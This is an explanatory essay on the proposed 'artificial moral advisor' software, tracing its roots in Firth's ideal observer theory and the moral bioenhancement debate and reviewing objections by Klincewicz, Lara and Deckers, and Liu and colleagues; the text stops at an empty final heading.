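# The Artificial Moral Advisor: Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal and the responses to it

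## The ideas behind the proposal, 1952 to 2015

In 2017, the Oxford philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed the artificial moral advisor (AMA), software that would help people act on their own moral principles. The user would supply the principles, and the program would gather the facts and recommend the option that best fits those principles.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, begin with the example of someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup. She does not know exactly what the cup is made of, or whether the waste from the nearest bin ever reaches a recycling plant, and she has no time to find out. So she often picks the wrong bin, even though nothing is wrong with her values. The same thing happens to a shopper who wants free-range eggs and goes by the picture on the box.

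The proposal draws on a 1952 theory about the meaning of moral words and on a much later debate over using drugs and genetic selection to make people morally better.

### Firth's ideal observer

The theory comes from the American philosopher Roderick Firth's paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". Firth was working in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. According to Ben-Moshe's summary in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth held that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The reaction might be a feeling of disapproval. The analysis does not need this imaginary observer to exist, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

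On this view the observer's reaction makes the act wrong. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that the observer does not merely detect wrongness that was already there. He also points out that the theory is not a decision procedure, so it does not require people to imagine themselves in the observer's place when they face a choice. Firth was analysing language and had no device in mind.

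He gave the observer six traits:

- It is omniscient about non-moral facts. (If it also knew the moral facts, the definition would explain moral terms by means of moral terms.)
- It is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can picture all those facts at once, along with the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if it were perceiving them.
- It is disinterested, and favours no person or thing merely for being that particular one.
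- It is dispassionate, so emotions do not sway it.
- It is consistent, and reacts in the same way to the same case.
- In every other respect it is a normal human being.

Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's reasons for some of the ideal observer's traits. Firth included omnipercipience because he thought people treat strangers worse than brothers largely through failing to imagine strangers' joys and sorrows. He considered giving the observer love and compassion but decided against it. He held that those feelings give a judge knowledge of other people and freedom from self-interest, both of which his observer already has. He accepted that any plausible account of such a being would be "a partial description of God".

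Firth made the ideal observer omniscient, rather than merely informed of the morally relevant facts, to avoid a circular definition. In his theory, a fact is relevant to an act if knowing it would change the ideal observer's reaction to the act. Because this defines relevance in terms of the ideal observer, he could not also define the ideal observer as someone who knows the relevant facts. Omniscience avoids the problem, although it includes knowledge that moral judgment does not seem to require, such as the weather on another planet when judging a theft.

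Firth considered a way out, which he credited to another American philosopher, Richard Brandt. An observer with the other traits but no particular beliefs would be given facts, and any fact that changed its reaction would count as relevant. Firth objected that the observer might know that a man and a woman are unmarried but not that they are engaged. If it then learned that the man had married someone else, its reaction would stay the same, so the test would count the marriage as irrelevant even though the man had broken a promise. Campbell repairs the test by removing the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and counting a fact as relevant if its removal ever changes the reaction. This seems to deal with the engagement, but Campbell offers it only as a definition, and no one could carry it out. A working program can neither know everything nor run Campbell's test, so it needs another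 standard of relevance. The AMA would take that standard from the user, which is its main departure from Firth.

### Brandt's and Harrison's comments

Brandt's 1955 discussion of Firth was friendly. One merit he listed, in a passage that Kawall reproduces, is that Firth's theory explains why people reject their own earlier opinions once they trace them to self-interest or missing information. Another is that it explains why people facing moral decisions value advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent. This second merit is the closest on his list to the later idea of an advisor.

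Brandt disagreed with Firth about absolutism. Firth wanted moral statements to mean the same thing whoever makes them, with no implicit reference to the speaker or the speaker's group. Brandt suggested that a relativist version, in which the meaning depends partly on the speaker, would keep at least most of the theory's other features. It would still be relational (rightness is a relation between an act and an observer), dispositional (it concerns how the observer would react), empirical, and objectivist, in that a sincere speaker can still be mistaken. Giubilini and Savulescu cite this passage in favour of a device that works from each user's principles, but it supports them less than it appears to. Brandt was discussing which features a theory of meaning can give up, and it doesn't follow that advice fitted to a person's existing principles is good advice.

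Jonathan Harrison criticized the theory more harshly in 1956, writing that it was "quite certain that nothing answers to the description" Firth had given. This is a weak objection to an analysis of meaning, as the example of the fragile glass shows. It is stronger as an objection about knowledge, because if nobody resembles the observer, it is hard to see how anyone could find out how it would react. Ben-Moshe presses this point and adds that it is unclear why the verdicts of so remote a judge should bind or motivate human beings. Kawall replies that people can predict reactions without sharing a point of view. They can work out how a bat will behave without having echolocation, and an informed person of decent character can tell what an ideal observer would think of torture. This reply works for easy cases, but Kawall concedes that in complex ones people will lack crucial facts and judge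 badly. Giubilini and Savulescu drew a practical suggestion from Harrison's objection, that software might bring people closer to being such a judge even if no human can be one.

Harrison's other complaint was that the theory leaves out emotion. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that Firth's observer does "react", and that Brandt read the reaction as a feeling of approval, so the theory keeps some emotion. They also admit that emotion's role in morality may go well beyond approval. Harrison's own revised theory still required dispassion, and *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (2010) argues against him that only a being with passions can supply a motive for action.

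### Reflective equilibrium

Unlike Firth's observer, people have to rethink their principles. Giubilini and Savulescu use reflective equilibrium, an idea best known from the political philosopher John Rawls, to explain how people might do this well. A person is in reflective equilibrium when her general principles agree with her considered judgments about particular cases. She reaches it by adjusting her principles, her judgments, or both.

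Suppose a utilitarian believes that she should always do the most good she can, but also feels that duty doesn't require her to give away half her income. To resolve the conflict, she can decide that the large gift is a duty after all, or weaken the principle so that it requires help only when the cost to her is modest. Either way she remains a utilitarian and reaches a *narrow* equilibrium. If she instead compares utilitarianism as a whole with rival outlooks, such as a religious or a rights-based one, and asks which of them she can accept, she is looking for a *wide* equilibrium, which is much harder to reach. Giubilini and Savulescu cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work suggests that liberals and conservatives start from different sets of moral intuitions and that reasoning does little to change them.

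### The dispute over moral bioenhancement

Before turning to software, Savulescu spent years defending a more invasive approach, moral bioenhancement, which uses biomedical means such as drugs or genetic selection to make people morally better. He defended it with the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson, and Klincewicz (2016) outlines their case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*. They argue that humans inherited a moral psychology suited to small groups, so people care about those closest to them and can be indifferent to enormous suffering among anonymous crowds. Modern technology has meanwhile made ecological disaster and apocalyptic war possible, and Persson and Savulescu regard this mismatch as a threat to the survival of the species. In their view, making people more intelligent would not be enough and might make things worse, because scientific progress also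 gives a malicious minority better means of doing harm.

They therefore define moral enhancement as an improvement in motivation, above all in altruism and the sense of justice. By this definition, someone who learns to reason better about ethics but cares no more about others than before has not become morally better. The British philosopher John Harris disagreed, and wanted to strengthen people's reasoning so that reasons would guide them instead of emotions. The drugs discussed as candidates in this literature include serotonin-related compounds to reduce aggression, oxytocin, and propranolol, a heart medicine that researchers have studied for its effect on racial bias.

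The best-known objections to enhancement come from writers whom Giubilini and Savulescu call bioconservatives. Michael Sandel argued that enhancement closes people off from "the unbidden" and so from appreciating life as a gift. Carl Elliott worried about authenticity, since the improved person may no longer be quite himself. Francis Fukuyama and others appealed to human dignity, and some held that human nature has value partly because of its limits. Giubilini and Savulescu note that these critics object mostly to the means. None of them objects to schooling that makes people kinder. A tool that stays outside the body and that people can ignore could therefore avoid their objections, and Giubilini and Savulescu later proposed the AMA as such a tool.

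Other objections do not depend on reverence for nature. Harris thought that moral bioenhancement would threaten freedom. Another objection is the "bootstrapping" problem. A person whose moral dispositions have changed must use those same dispositions to judge whether the change was for the better, so she might have become too utilitarian or too empathetic without being able to tell. Giubilini and Savulescu reply, fairly, that education has the same problem. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that calling a drug's effect "moral enhancement" assumes a particular and contested account of what acting morally is. If making people behave more pleasantly were enough, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana would also count as moral enhancers.

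### Savulescu and Maslen's "moral AI"

Software seemed best able to avoid objections like Sparrow's, because a program can start from what each user already believes, whereas a drug pushes everyone who takes it in the same direction. Savulescu and Maslen made this argument in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015), two years before the AMA paper. They wrote that disagreement about right action is a problem for some biomedical interventions, but that an AI fitted to the individual would preserve the plurality of moral values and even increase users' autonomy by helping them overcome their psychological limits.

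The design, which Klincewicz quotes at length, has four parts. An environment monitor collects morally relevant information about the user's surroundings, and a prompter draws attention to situations that call for moral care. An adviser suggests what to do. An observer monitors the user, including the bodily states that affect judgment. This is "weak" AI, which gathers and computes data to assist a human decision but has no moral understanding.

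Before giving any advice, the system would show the user a list of values and ask for a weight between 0 and 1 for each. The suggested list has nine entries: autonomy, benevolence, not harming others, justice or fairness, legality, environmental protection, family and other close relationships, keeping duties and promises, and maximising net utility. For every option open to the user, the program would then work out how far it upholds or compromises each value, from 1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises), and scale the result by the weight. The natural reading is a weighted sum:

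score of an option = (weight × effect on value 1) + (weight × effect on value 2) + …

Savulescu and Maslen imagine a user who gives a weight of 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to legality and 0 to the environment. Suppose he wants to get rid of a tin of old paint. Dumping it in a disused quarry hurts nobody, breaks the law and pollutes the ground, so it scores (1 × 0) + (0.5 × −1) + (0 × −1) = −0.5. Taking it to the council depot scores +0.5. The program recommends the depot, but only because dumping is illegal. If dumping were legal, both options would score zero, however badly the paint polluted the ground.

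The arithmetic has some odd consequences. The list includes net utility as well as benevolence and not harming, so a user who weights all three counts the same benefits and harms twice. A sum also lets enough small gains outweigh a broken promise, which many people who value promises would not accept. The system would also adjust the weights to match the user's conduct, so legality would gain weight if the user repeatedly put it ahead of fairness. That makes sense when behaviour reveals what the user values, but if the user has failed to act on their values, the new weights would reflect that failure.

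Besides ranking options, the system would warn users about influences on their judgment. Lack of sleep and high testosterone both make utilitarian decisions more likely, so the system might tell a tired user that his present view may not match his more lasting principles. It could also suggest that someone making a decision about fairness do so without knowing the candidates' sex.

Klincewicz doubts that any of this would make people better. He imagines John, who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese man and does not report it because he is prejudiced against Chinese people. A prompt might help if the prejudice is unconscious, but if John holds it knowingly, he will treat the fact that the victim is Chinese as another reason to do nothing and explain the advice away. Klincewicz would prefer a system that argues with its users from moral theories such as Kant's or utilitarianism. His objection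 also shows how far Savulescu had moved from his earlier position with Persson, since a program that applies a person's values more accurately need not improve that person's motives.

Savulescu and Maslen had anticipated part of this by distinguishing pluralism from relativism and writing that common human morality "does require some objective standards". Klincewicz accepts that they are therefore not relativists. But limits on which values a user may enter would not stop John, who gives justice and benevolence the highest possible weight and doesn't think they apply to the man in front of him.

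## The 2018 paper: how the advisor would work and how its authors defend it

Giubilini and Savulescu submitted their paper on the AMA to *Philosophy & Technology* in August 2015. The journal accepted it in March 2016, put it online in December 2017 and included it in its 2018 volume. Because the paper was written years before that volume, its models for the advisor are smartphone apps and IBM Watson, a program that could interpret ordinary language and search medical databases for a likely diagnosis.

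### Why people need advice

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that people fall short of their own moral standards in three ways. They are "suboptimal information processors", who lack the relevant facts or the time to use them, and who think an outcome is more likely because they fear it. They are also suboptimal moral judges, because racist intuitions can distort the judgments of even people committed to equality. And they are suboptimal moral agents, because weakness of will, or a bodily state such as low blood sugar, can stop them from doing what they judge best.

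Software can help with missing facts, but it is less clear how its advice would help with weakness of will, because someone who ignores her own judgment can also ignore the advice.

In one example, governments responded to outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s with military quarantines, but did not do the same for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which had higher rates of illness and death. Giubilini and Savulescu blame the alarm that sudden outbreaks cause, which they say leads people to apply their principles about liberty and privacy inconsistently. The example is weak because mosquitoes spread malaria and casual contact does not spread HIV, so quarantine would do less good against either, and a consistent government might still treat these diseases differently from plague.

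### From a restaurant app to a moral advisor

The mechanism comes from an ordinary app for finding restaurants, which works in four steps:

1. It takes in information, such as the layout of the city.
2. It models that information by the user's criteria, for instance as a map of places that are close and cheap.
3. It performs the task, which here means picking out the restaurants that fit.
4. It returns the result to the user.

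Watson follows the same steps when it interprets a patient's description of her symptoms, checks it against medical data and family history, and suggests a diagnosis. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that adding a moral criterion does not change this procedure. A user who cares about animals adds "no meat from intensive farms" to "close and cheap", and the app searches for it the same way it searches for a price. An American group, the Humane Eating Project, already had an app of this kind.

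They are right about this criterion, but it is easy to apply because anyone can check what a restaurant serves. A criterion such as "treat people fairly" would need a good deal of interpretation before a program could search for it.

The AMA would also estimate the expected utility of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A strict utilitarian's AMA would rely on that figure alone, while other people's would weigh it against other criteria, such as religious ones. In an epidemic, the program could estimate how far a disease will spread and recommend the most effective policy that respects privacy and autonomy as far as possible.

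Most people have no moral theory they could enter into a program. The AMA would therefore prompt the user to say what she thinks appropriate in various circumstances, store her answers, and work out rules that suit her. Someone looking for dinner might see a list of concerns, such as animal welfare and fair trade, and the program would save her choice for next time. Giubilini and Savulescu expect these suggestions to educate people. They do not discuss the influence that whoever writes the list would have on users.

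The program could rank options by how well each complies with the user's standards. It could also share information with the people around her, so it could remind her before she booked a table that her partner is vegetarian.

Users who would rather not specify their principles could pick a ready-made version. Catholic moral experts would write the criteria for a "Catholic AMA", and utilitarian philosophers would write those for a utilitarian one. Giubilini and Savulescu take their idea of a moral expert from the philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote that deciding whether to eat meat requires facts about animal suffering, farming methods, human health and the world's food supply, and a way to combine them with one's moral views. A program could collect the facts faster than any philosopher. But a Catholic AMA would also have to take a position wherever Catholics disagree about what their faith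 requires, and its user would in effect be leaving that decision to the experts.

### A worked example

The paper contains no algorithm and does not explain how the AMA would combine criteria that conflict. The following illustration, which is not from the paper, uses a weighted sum like the one Savulescu and Maslen's earlier design implies.

Suppose restaurant A scores 0.9 on animal welfare and 0.3 on workers' pay, while restaurant B scores 0.5 and 0.8. For a user who gives welfare a weight of 0.7 and pay a weight of 0.3, the totals are:

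A = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.72

B = (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.59

The program recommends A. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B wins by 0.68 to 0.54. If the two weights add up to 1, the ranking flips when the welfare weight is 5/9, or about 0.56. Someone who cares slightly more about animals than about workers might as easily say 0.55 as 0.6, and the program would recommend B at 0.55 and A at 0.6.

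The result also depends on the scores. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A wins by 0.66 to 0.62, but if B's welfare score were 0.6 instead of 0.5, B would win by 0.68 to 0.66. Deciding whether a free-range chicken dish deserves 0.5 or 0.6 is partly a moral judgment, so even in this simple case, not all the values come from the user. A ranked list would help if it also showed how close the options were.

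### The AMA and Firth's ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu compare the AMA with each trait of the imagined judge in Firth's theory.

| Trait | Firth's ideal observer | The AMA |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that the user's criteria make relevant |
| Omnipercipient | Pictures all the facts at once | Processes more facts than a person can |
| Disinterested | Favours no particular person or thing | Does the same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
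| Dispassionate | Has no emotions that could sway it | Does not either, but may advise on which emotions are appropriate |
| Consistent | Reacts in the same way to the same case | Gives the same output for the same input |
| Otherwise normal | Resembles an ordinary human being | Is not a person, but has a normal person as its user |
| Absolutist | Judges without reference to anyone's own views | Judges by the user's principles, within limits |

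The exception under "disinterested" is large, because it lets a user tell the AMA to put her own interests first. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that many definitions of morality exclude this.

The AMA's advice is always conditional: if these are your principles, you ought to do *x*. This can mean two things, and the paper does not separate them. It might mean that holding the principles is enough to make the act right, in which case a committed racist ought to discriminate. Or it might mean that a person ought not to hold the principles while failing to act on them, which leaves her free to drop the principles instead. Only the second reading is plausible. On that reading, the AMA can detect inconsistency, but it leaves open whether the principles are any good.

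The paper also sets a weak standard of consistency, requiring only that the AMA give the same output whenever the criteria, the relevant facts and the type of request are the same. A program that always recommended the nearest restaurant would meet it. The paper does not set a more demanding test, such as requiring the AMA to treat similar cases alike, so that its advice about eggs fits its advice about chicken.

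### Counterintuitive advice

An advisor that corrects for human limitations will sometimes recommend things that seem wrong to the user, who may then ignore the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that this is one of the advisor's strengths, because a surprising answer pushes the user towards reflective equilibrium. For the utilitarian who balks at giving away half her income, the AMA's advice would show that her principle and her judgment conflict. She could then revise either one, or follow a milder version of the advice and give away a third of her income. The AMA would store her revised criteria and use them in future.

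This reply fits badly with the rest of the paper. The case for the AMA is that intuitions are unreliable, yet here the feeling that a large donation is too much may overrule the principle. That feeling could be a sound moral judgment or self-interest, and the AMA does not help the user tell which. Because it stores each revision, its advice could also drift towards whatever she already finds comfortable.

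### Moral filters

If users supply the principles, the AMA would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore add "moral filters", which limit both the principles the AMA accepts and the advice it gives. It might, for example, refuse to advise anyone to kill or steal. A pool of moral experts would help choose the filters. Users could follow whatever morality they liked within these limits, which is why the AMA is only *quasi*-relativistic.

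Giubilini and Savulescu justify the filters on political grounds. Liberal societies already enforce respect, tolerance and the protection of life against people who reject those principles, without first settling whether morality is objective. The AMA would do the same. They add that even a relativist can think some moral systems are better than others.

Giubilini and Savulescu admit that killing or stealing is occasionally right, for instance to save someone from starving. The filtered AMA would be unreliable then, but they argue that its users would be no worse off than people without one, provided the users know about this limit and can ignore the advice. Later versions might be able to distinguish killing someone who is about to blow up a building from killing innocent people in a terrorist attack.

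This defence works for shopping and restaurants but is less convincing for the epidemic example. Policies there can differ in who lives and dies, and officials might rely on the program because they have no time to think. Philosophers later criticised the filters more directly, partly over who chooses them.

### What the AMA would do about emotions

The remaining objection is that morality depends on emotion, which the AMA lacks. Giubilini and Savulescu answer by asking what emotions do for moral judgment, and they find four functions:

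- **Shortcuts.** Emotions stand in for calculations that people have no time to make. The AMA would do the calculations.
- **Attention.** Disgust, which probably began as a defence against poisons and parasites, can alert people to antisocial behaviour before they have thought about it. It also leads some people to condemn homosexuality for no good reason. The AMA would point out whatever matters by the user's own standards.
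- **Approval.** On one view, which goes back to David Hume, judging something right simply is approving of it. They concede that the AMA cannot do this for anyone.
- **Motivation.** Some patients with brain damage know how they should behave and do not behave that way, because they no longer feel sympathy, shame or guilt. The AMA could not supply these feelings, but it could monitor the user's body and warn her about states that might distort her judgment or conduct.

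Their claim about attention is too strong. Pity can make a person notice suffering that her stated principles don't cover, and a program that searches by those principles would miss it.

For monitoring, they describe a system for caring for elderly people in which sensors in clothing detect fear and software turns on a light or calls for help. They suggest a similar device could advise someone with low blood sugar to postpone an argument. They also suggest neurofeedback, in which people watch a live display of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

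### Blood sugar and neurofeedback since 2014

The suggestion about blood sugar relies on a 2014 study of married couples by Bushman and colleagues. For three weeks, participants measured their blood glucose and stuck pins into a voodoo doll representing their spouse. Lower glucose readings were associated with more pins. In a later laboratory task, people with lower average glucose also subjected their spouses to more unpleasant noise.

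Lange and Kurzban (2014), in *Sugar levels relate to aggression in couples without supporting the glucose model*, accepted the correlation but rejected the explanation that glucose fuels self-control. Bushman and colleagues had not measured self-control, and the people who chose louder noise had low glucose in general but may not have been short of it when they chose. Age could explain part of the pattern, since older people tend to have higher glucose and be less aggressive. Attempts to replicate the glucose model had also failed. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* describes an analysis of 19 tests of the model in which the spread of results suggested false positives or selective reporting.

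The everyday link between hunger and bad temper has held up better. Swami, Hochstöger and colleagues (2022), in *Hangry in the field*, collected 9,142 reports from 64 people over three weeks and found that they felt angrier and more irritable when they were hungrier. But a sensor may add little to what people can already feel. Kaduk, Kaeber and colleagues (2025), in *Glucose levels are associated with mood, but the association is mediated*, fitted 90 healthy adults with glucose sensors for four weeks and asked them up to twice a day about their mood and hunger. Low glucose went with lower mood only when people also reported being hungry. The study measured happiness and sadness, so it does not settle the question about aggression, but it suggests that an AMA could get most of the benefit of a sensor by asking the user whether she has eaten.

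Giubilini and Savulescu pointed to a contact lens that Google was developing to track glucose. According to Reuters' *Alphabet unit halts glucose-detecting contact lens project* (2018), its developer put the project on hold because glucose levels in tears did not match those in blood consistently enough. The sensors that Kaduk and colleagues used sit on the upper arm and work well, so the hardware is no longer the obstacle.

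Neurofeedback has had weaker results. The suggestion is based on an experiment by Moll, Weingartner and colleagues (2014), *Voluntary Enhancement of Neural Signatures of Affiliative Emotion Using fMRI Neurofeedback*. People lay in a brain scanner and recalled moments of tenderness towards friends or family, and moments of pride. Twelve of them watched a ring that became smoother as their brain activity came to look more typical of tenderness, while twelve others saw rings that changed at random. By the last run, software correctly classified 75% of the feedback group's tenderness scans and about 55% of the control group's. Guessing would give 50%. But neither group reported feeling more tenderness than before, and the experiment did not test whether anyone behaved better.

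A follow-up, *Emotion Regulation Using Virtual Environments and Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback*, was only a technical proof of concept with eight participants. More recently, in *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood*, Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues (2026) trained healthy volunteers over six sessions to control two brain regions involved in emotion. They found no consistent training effect. Changes in mood depended on how successful people felt, which looks more like a placebo effect than a result of the training.

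Medical trials of neurofeedback are not encouraging either. The University of Southampton's *Neurofeedback may not be effective in reducing ADHD symptoms* (2024) describes a meta-analysis of 38 randomised trials that found little evidence of benefit. For post-traumatic stress disorder, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* reports inconclusive results when the comparison group also received an active treatment. Giubilini and Savulescu had called the research "still in its infancy" and made their suggestion conditional on its success. The research has not met that condition so far, and the AMA is better off without neurofeedback.

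### The challenge to bioconservatives

Removing neurofeedback would also help Giubilini and Savulescu's argument against the bioconservatives. They claim only to have shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who rejects the AMA has to explain what is wrong with it. They do not claim that the AMA is better than drugs or genetic selection, since that depends on whether the critics are right. Their challenge is fair to someone who objects only to biomedical means, as long as the AMA is the basic advisor. An AMA that monitored its user's body and trained her brain would be much closer to what bioconservatives oppose.

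The AMA also has a version of the bootstrapping problem. Giubilini and Savulescu think the AMA has an advantage because checking a program's advice is easier than introspection. They admit that this does not solve the problem, because the user would judge the advice by the same criteria that produced it. They hope that some answers will surprise her and make her reconsider.

Advice that surprises a user can reveal a conflict between her principles and her intuitions, but if both contain the same error, the advice won't surprise her. A sexist whose principles and intuitions agree, for example, would find the AMA's advice reasonable. A more promising remedy, which the paper mentions only in passing, is for the AMA to show a user what other people's advisors have recommended. That would give her a point of view she had not supplied herself.

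### Relativism as a first step

Giubilini and Savulescu write that ethical relativism "is not a defensible position" and call a relativistic AMA "a practical first step towards non-relativism". These claims are consistent, since a teacher can start from what a pupil believes without thinking that the pupil is right. The AMA would show users the full consequences of their actions and suggest other values, and more advanced versions might report what admired moral leaders chose in similar situations.

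To move users towards a better morality, the AMA would need a standard of progress that does not come from them, and the filters are too minimal to provide one. Somebody would also have to choose the moral leaders. A Catholic and a utilitarian would draw up different lists, and the paper gives no method for choosing between the lists. Giubilini and Savulescu speak of aiming for "at least a rational intersubjectivity", meaning agreement that reasonable people could reach, but they do not explain how an advisor built around one person's values would achieve it.

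This affects their claim that the AMA would respect and even enhance autonomy by letting people put their own moral outlook into practice. They also hope it would be an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". Persuasion by argument is compatible with autonomy, and Klincewicz's alternative, a machine that openly argues from moral theories, would persuade in that way. But Giubilini and Savulescu also mention personal stories, games and "psychologically engaging cues" that would encourage compassion. Some of these could change a user's values without giving her a reason she could examine.

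A user who asks the AMA which restaurant best fits her principles isn't asking it to change them. The AMA could still acceptably suggest new principles if it told her when it was applying her values and when it was trying to change them, and if she could turn the persuasion off. The paper includes neither safeguard. It relies on her freedom to reject the advice, which protects her much less when the AMA is also trying to change the values she would use to judge that advice.

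## Objections from philosophers and psychologists, 2019 to 2024

Lara and Deckers (2019) also addressed the user's freedom to reject the AMA's advice in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. They argued that accepting or refusing a recommendation is too small a role for someone who wants to become a better moral agent.

### Three types of advisor

Lara and Deckers sort proposals for moral AI by how much each leaves to the user. An *exhaustive* advisor works out what is right, and people obey it. An *auxiliary* advisor applies values the user supplies and leaves the final decision to her. Lara and Deckers put the AMA in this category, along with Savulescu and Maslen's earlier design. They favour a *Socratic* advisor, which questions the user's reasoning and has no values of its own.

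The exhaustive type has few defenders. The boldest of them, Eric Dietrich, thinks humans should build morally superior robots and then die out. Lara and Deckers object that people who always obeyed a machine could never correct its morality in the way that later generations corrected earlier views on slavery. They also fear what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgments because they no longer practice making them.

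One of Lara and Deckers's examples also applies to the AMA. Geoff, who has always eaten mussels, finds unknown animals on a beach that look just like mussels. As he lowers one into boiling water, it says "cook me", and he is so moved that he may change his mind. They think a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels, because it can only use criteria that somebody fixed in advance. The example counts against an advisor that checks only for what its user has specified, though a current language model would flag a talking mussel as unusual.

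They make two objections to auxiliary advisors. The first is that the user becomes passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or refuse the advice, without needing to understand how it follows from them. The second is that her values go unexamined. People rarely revise their values anyway, and they may be even less inclined to when a seemingly reliable machine bases its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen had admitted that their own system might encourage deference more than reflection.

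Lara and Deckers's first charge is partly unfair. They describe the AMA as a choice between ready-made versions, such as a Catholic one, but Giubilini and Savulescu present that as only one option. Other users would answer questions and see ranked alternatives. Still, the questions serve mainly to set up the program, and Giubilini and Savulescu don't require the AMA to show how it reached its ranking.

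The second charge is stronger, because the AMA relies mainly on surprising advice to make its users reflect.

### The Socratic assistant

With a Socratic assistant, the user proposes an answer, the software examines it, and the user has the last word. Lara and Deckers give the assistant six tasks:

- **Facts.** It checks whether a judgment depends on a false empirical claim.
- **Concepts.** It warns the user when a word such as "person" or "death" has several meanings.
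- **Logic.** It points out fallacies and conflicting justifications, as when someone defends one act by its effect on everyone's happiness and another by a duty that ignores happiness.
- **Plausibility.** It explains the main positions in ethics and tells the user when her view departs sharply from common sense.
- **Limitations.** It monitors conditions that impair judgment, such as tiredness, hunger and noise.
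- **Execution.** It advises her on how to carry out her decision.

It would ask questions such as "Is this your last reason?" and "What makes you think that?"

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the design under the name SocrAI and defends it on grounds of autonomy. For him, a person is autonomous if she has examined her values, identifies with them and has the resolve to act on them. An AMA may respect her autonomy, but it does not increase it, because it does the reasoning for her. SocrAI would train her to reason for herself. It would also use virtual reality to help her understand how others think and feel. It would not look like a human or an animal, so that she did not become attached to it.

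Lara thought such software would have more information and patience than a human teacher but would be worse at conversation, a weakness that language models have since largely removed. He conceded that only people who already value an examined life would put up with so much questioning. This limits the proposal as a replacement for the AMA, whose typical user is shopping in a supermarket and has no time to think.

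The two designs are also closer than Lara and Deckers suggest. The sixth task they give their Socratic assistant is to tell the user which behaviour best fits her moral position, which is the AMA's main task. The difference is that the Socratic assistant makes her defend the position first.

The assistant is also less neutral than Lara wants. One of its questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" In a society that accepted slavery, it would ask this of abolitionists but not of slaveholders. Lara and Deckers intend the question only as a prompt to think carefully, but it would still put the burden of justification on reformers.

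### Do people have stable values to enter?

Both designs assume that people can state their moral views. In *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), Liu, Moore and other psychologists and philosophers, including Vallor, question the AMA's reliance on this assumption.

The first objection is that whoever writes the moral filters must favour some moral principles over others, although there is no consensus on which. A filter such as "avoid racial discrimination" could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and "avoid all violence" would rule out tackling an armed attacker.

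Giubilini and Savulescu could accept that the filters are not neutral, since they defend them on political grounds. Their reply that exceptions are rare is plausible for killing and stealing, but harder to defend for choosing between shops, which people do every day. A programmer could add an exception for minority-owned businesses, but some users would regard that preference as discrimination, so the exception would not be neutral either.

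Liu and colleagues object mainly that people don't have one stable set of values. They cite research that describes two systems by which the brain values actions. One attaches a learned value directly to an action, so that pushing someone feels wrong whatever the result. The other predicts where each action will lead and values the outcome. The balance between them shifts with time, experience, incentives and the complexity of the task. Judgments also depend on whether a harm involves physical contact, and on whether it comes from acting or failing to act. Liu and colleagues conclude that a person is never free of such influences, and so can never enter her "true" values into the advisor.

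They add that people praise and blame by different rules. Blame depends heavily on whether someone caused harm intentionally, whereas praise depends more on motive. An AMA that applied one principle to both might be as consistent as its user wants and still give advice that feels wrong to her.

Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they call the AMA's picture of the user static, because the AMA could ask her which criteria she wants to use on a particular occasion and would store her revisions. But their evidence does raise a problem for how the AMA learns her principles, since it would infer them from judgments that framing affects.

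Liu and colleagues also regard variation as a necessary and perhaps valuable part of moral thinking, but this is true of only some variation. Someone who watches the video of George Floyd's murder may have good reason to give racial justice more weight afterwards, but a change in how a question is worded is not a good reason to change one's answer. An advisor could ask the user the same question in several ways and show her where her answers differ, so that she could think about the inconsistency.

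### What people do with advice

Liu and colleagues agree that relying on the AMA could cause deskilling, but they point out that people can ignore its advice or look for a second opinion.

Liu and colleagues compare the AMA's user to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he already has some idea of what that priest will tell him, so in choosing an adviser he partly chooses the answer. They infer that taking advice, including the AMA's, does not relieve the user of responsibility for what she does.

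This is right about the choice to rely on the AMA, but it doesn't settle who is to blame for every mistake. Suppose a shopper follows the AMA's advice and buys eggs from caged hens because a supplier falsified its records. Most of the blame belongs to the supplier, because she had no reason to doubt the information. She would deserve more blame if she had ignored warnings that the data were poor.

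Liu and colleagues also argue that a user must already know what good moral advice is to recognise it, and that a user who knows this hardly needs the AMA. But people can often recognise a good reason that they would not have thought of themselves. Much of the AMA's advice is also factual, and users don't need moral expertise to learn facts such as which bin's contents go to a recycling plant.

Liu and colleagues' point about motivated reasoning is more damaging. People tend to accept information that fits their outlook and attack information that does not, and education does not reduce the tendency. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgment when it matched their political and moral intuitions. This threatens Giubilini and Savulescu's claim that surprising advice leads to reflection, because users are most likely to dismiss advice that surprises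 them. If the AMA learned from those rejections, it could become what Liu and colleagues call "self-reinforcing cheerleading". A company competing for users would have a commercial reason to let that happen.

The same evidence counts against the Socratic assistant, since a user can brush off an awkward question as easily as an awkward recommendation.

### An advisor for doctors

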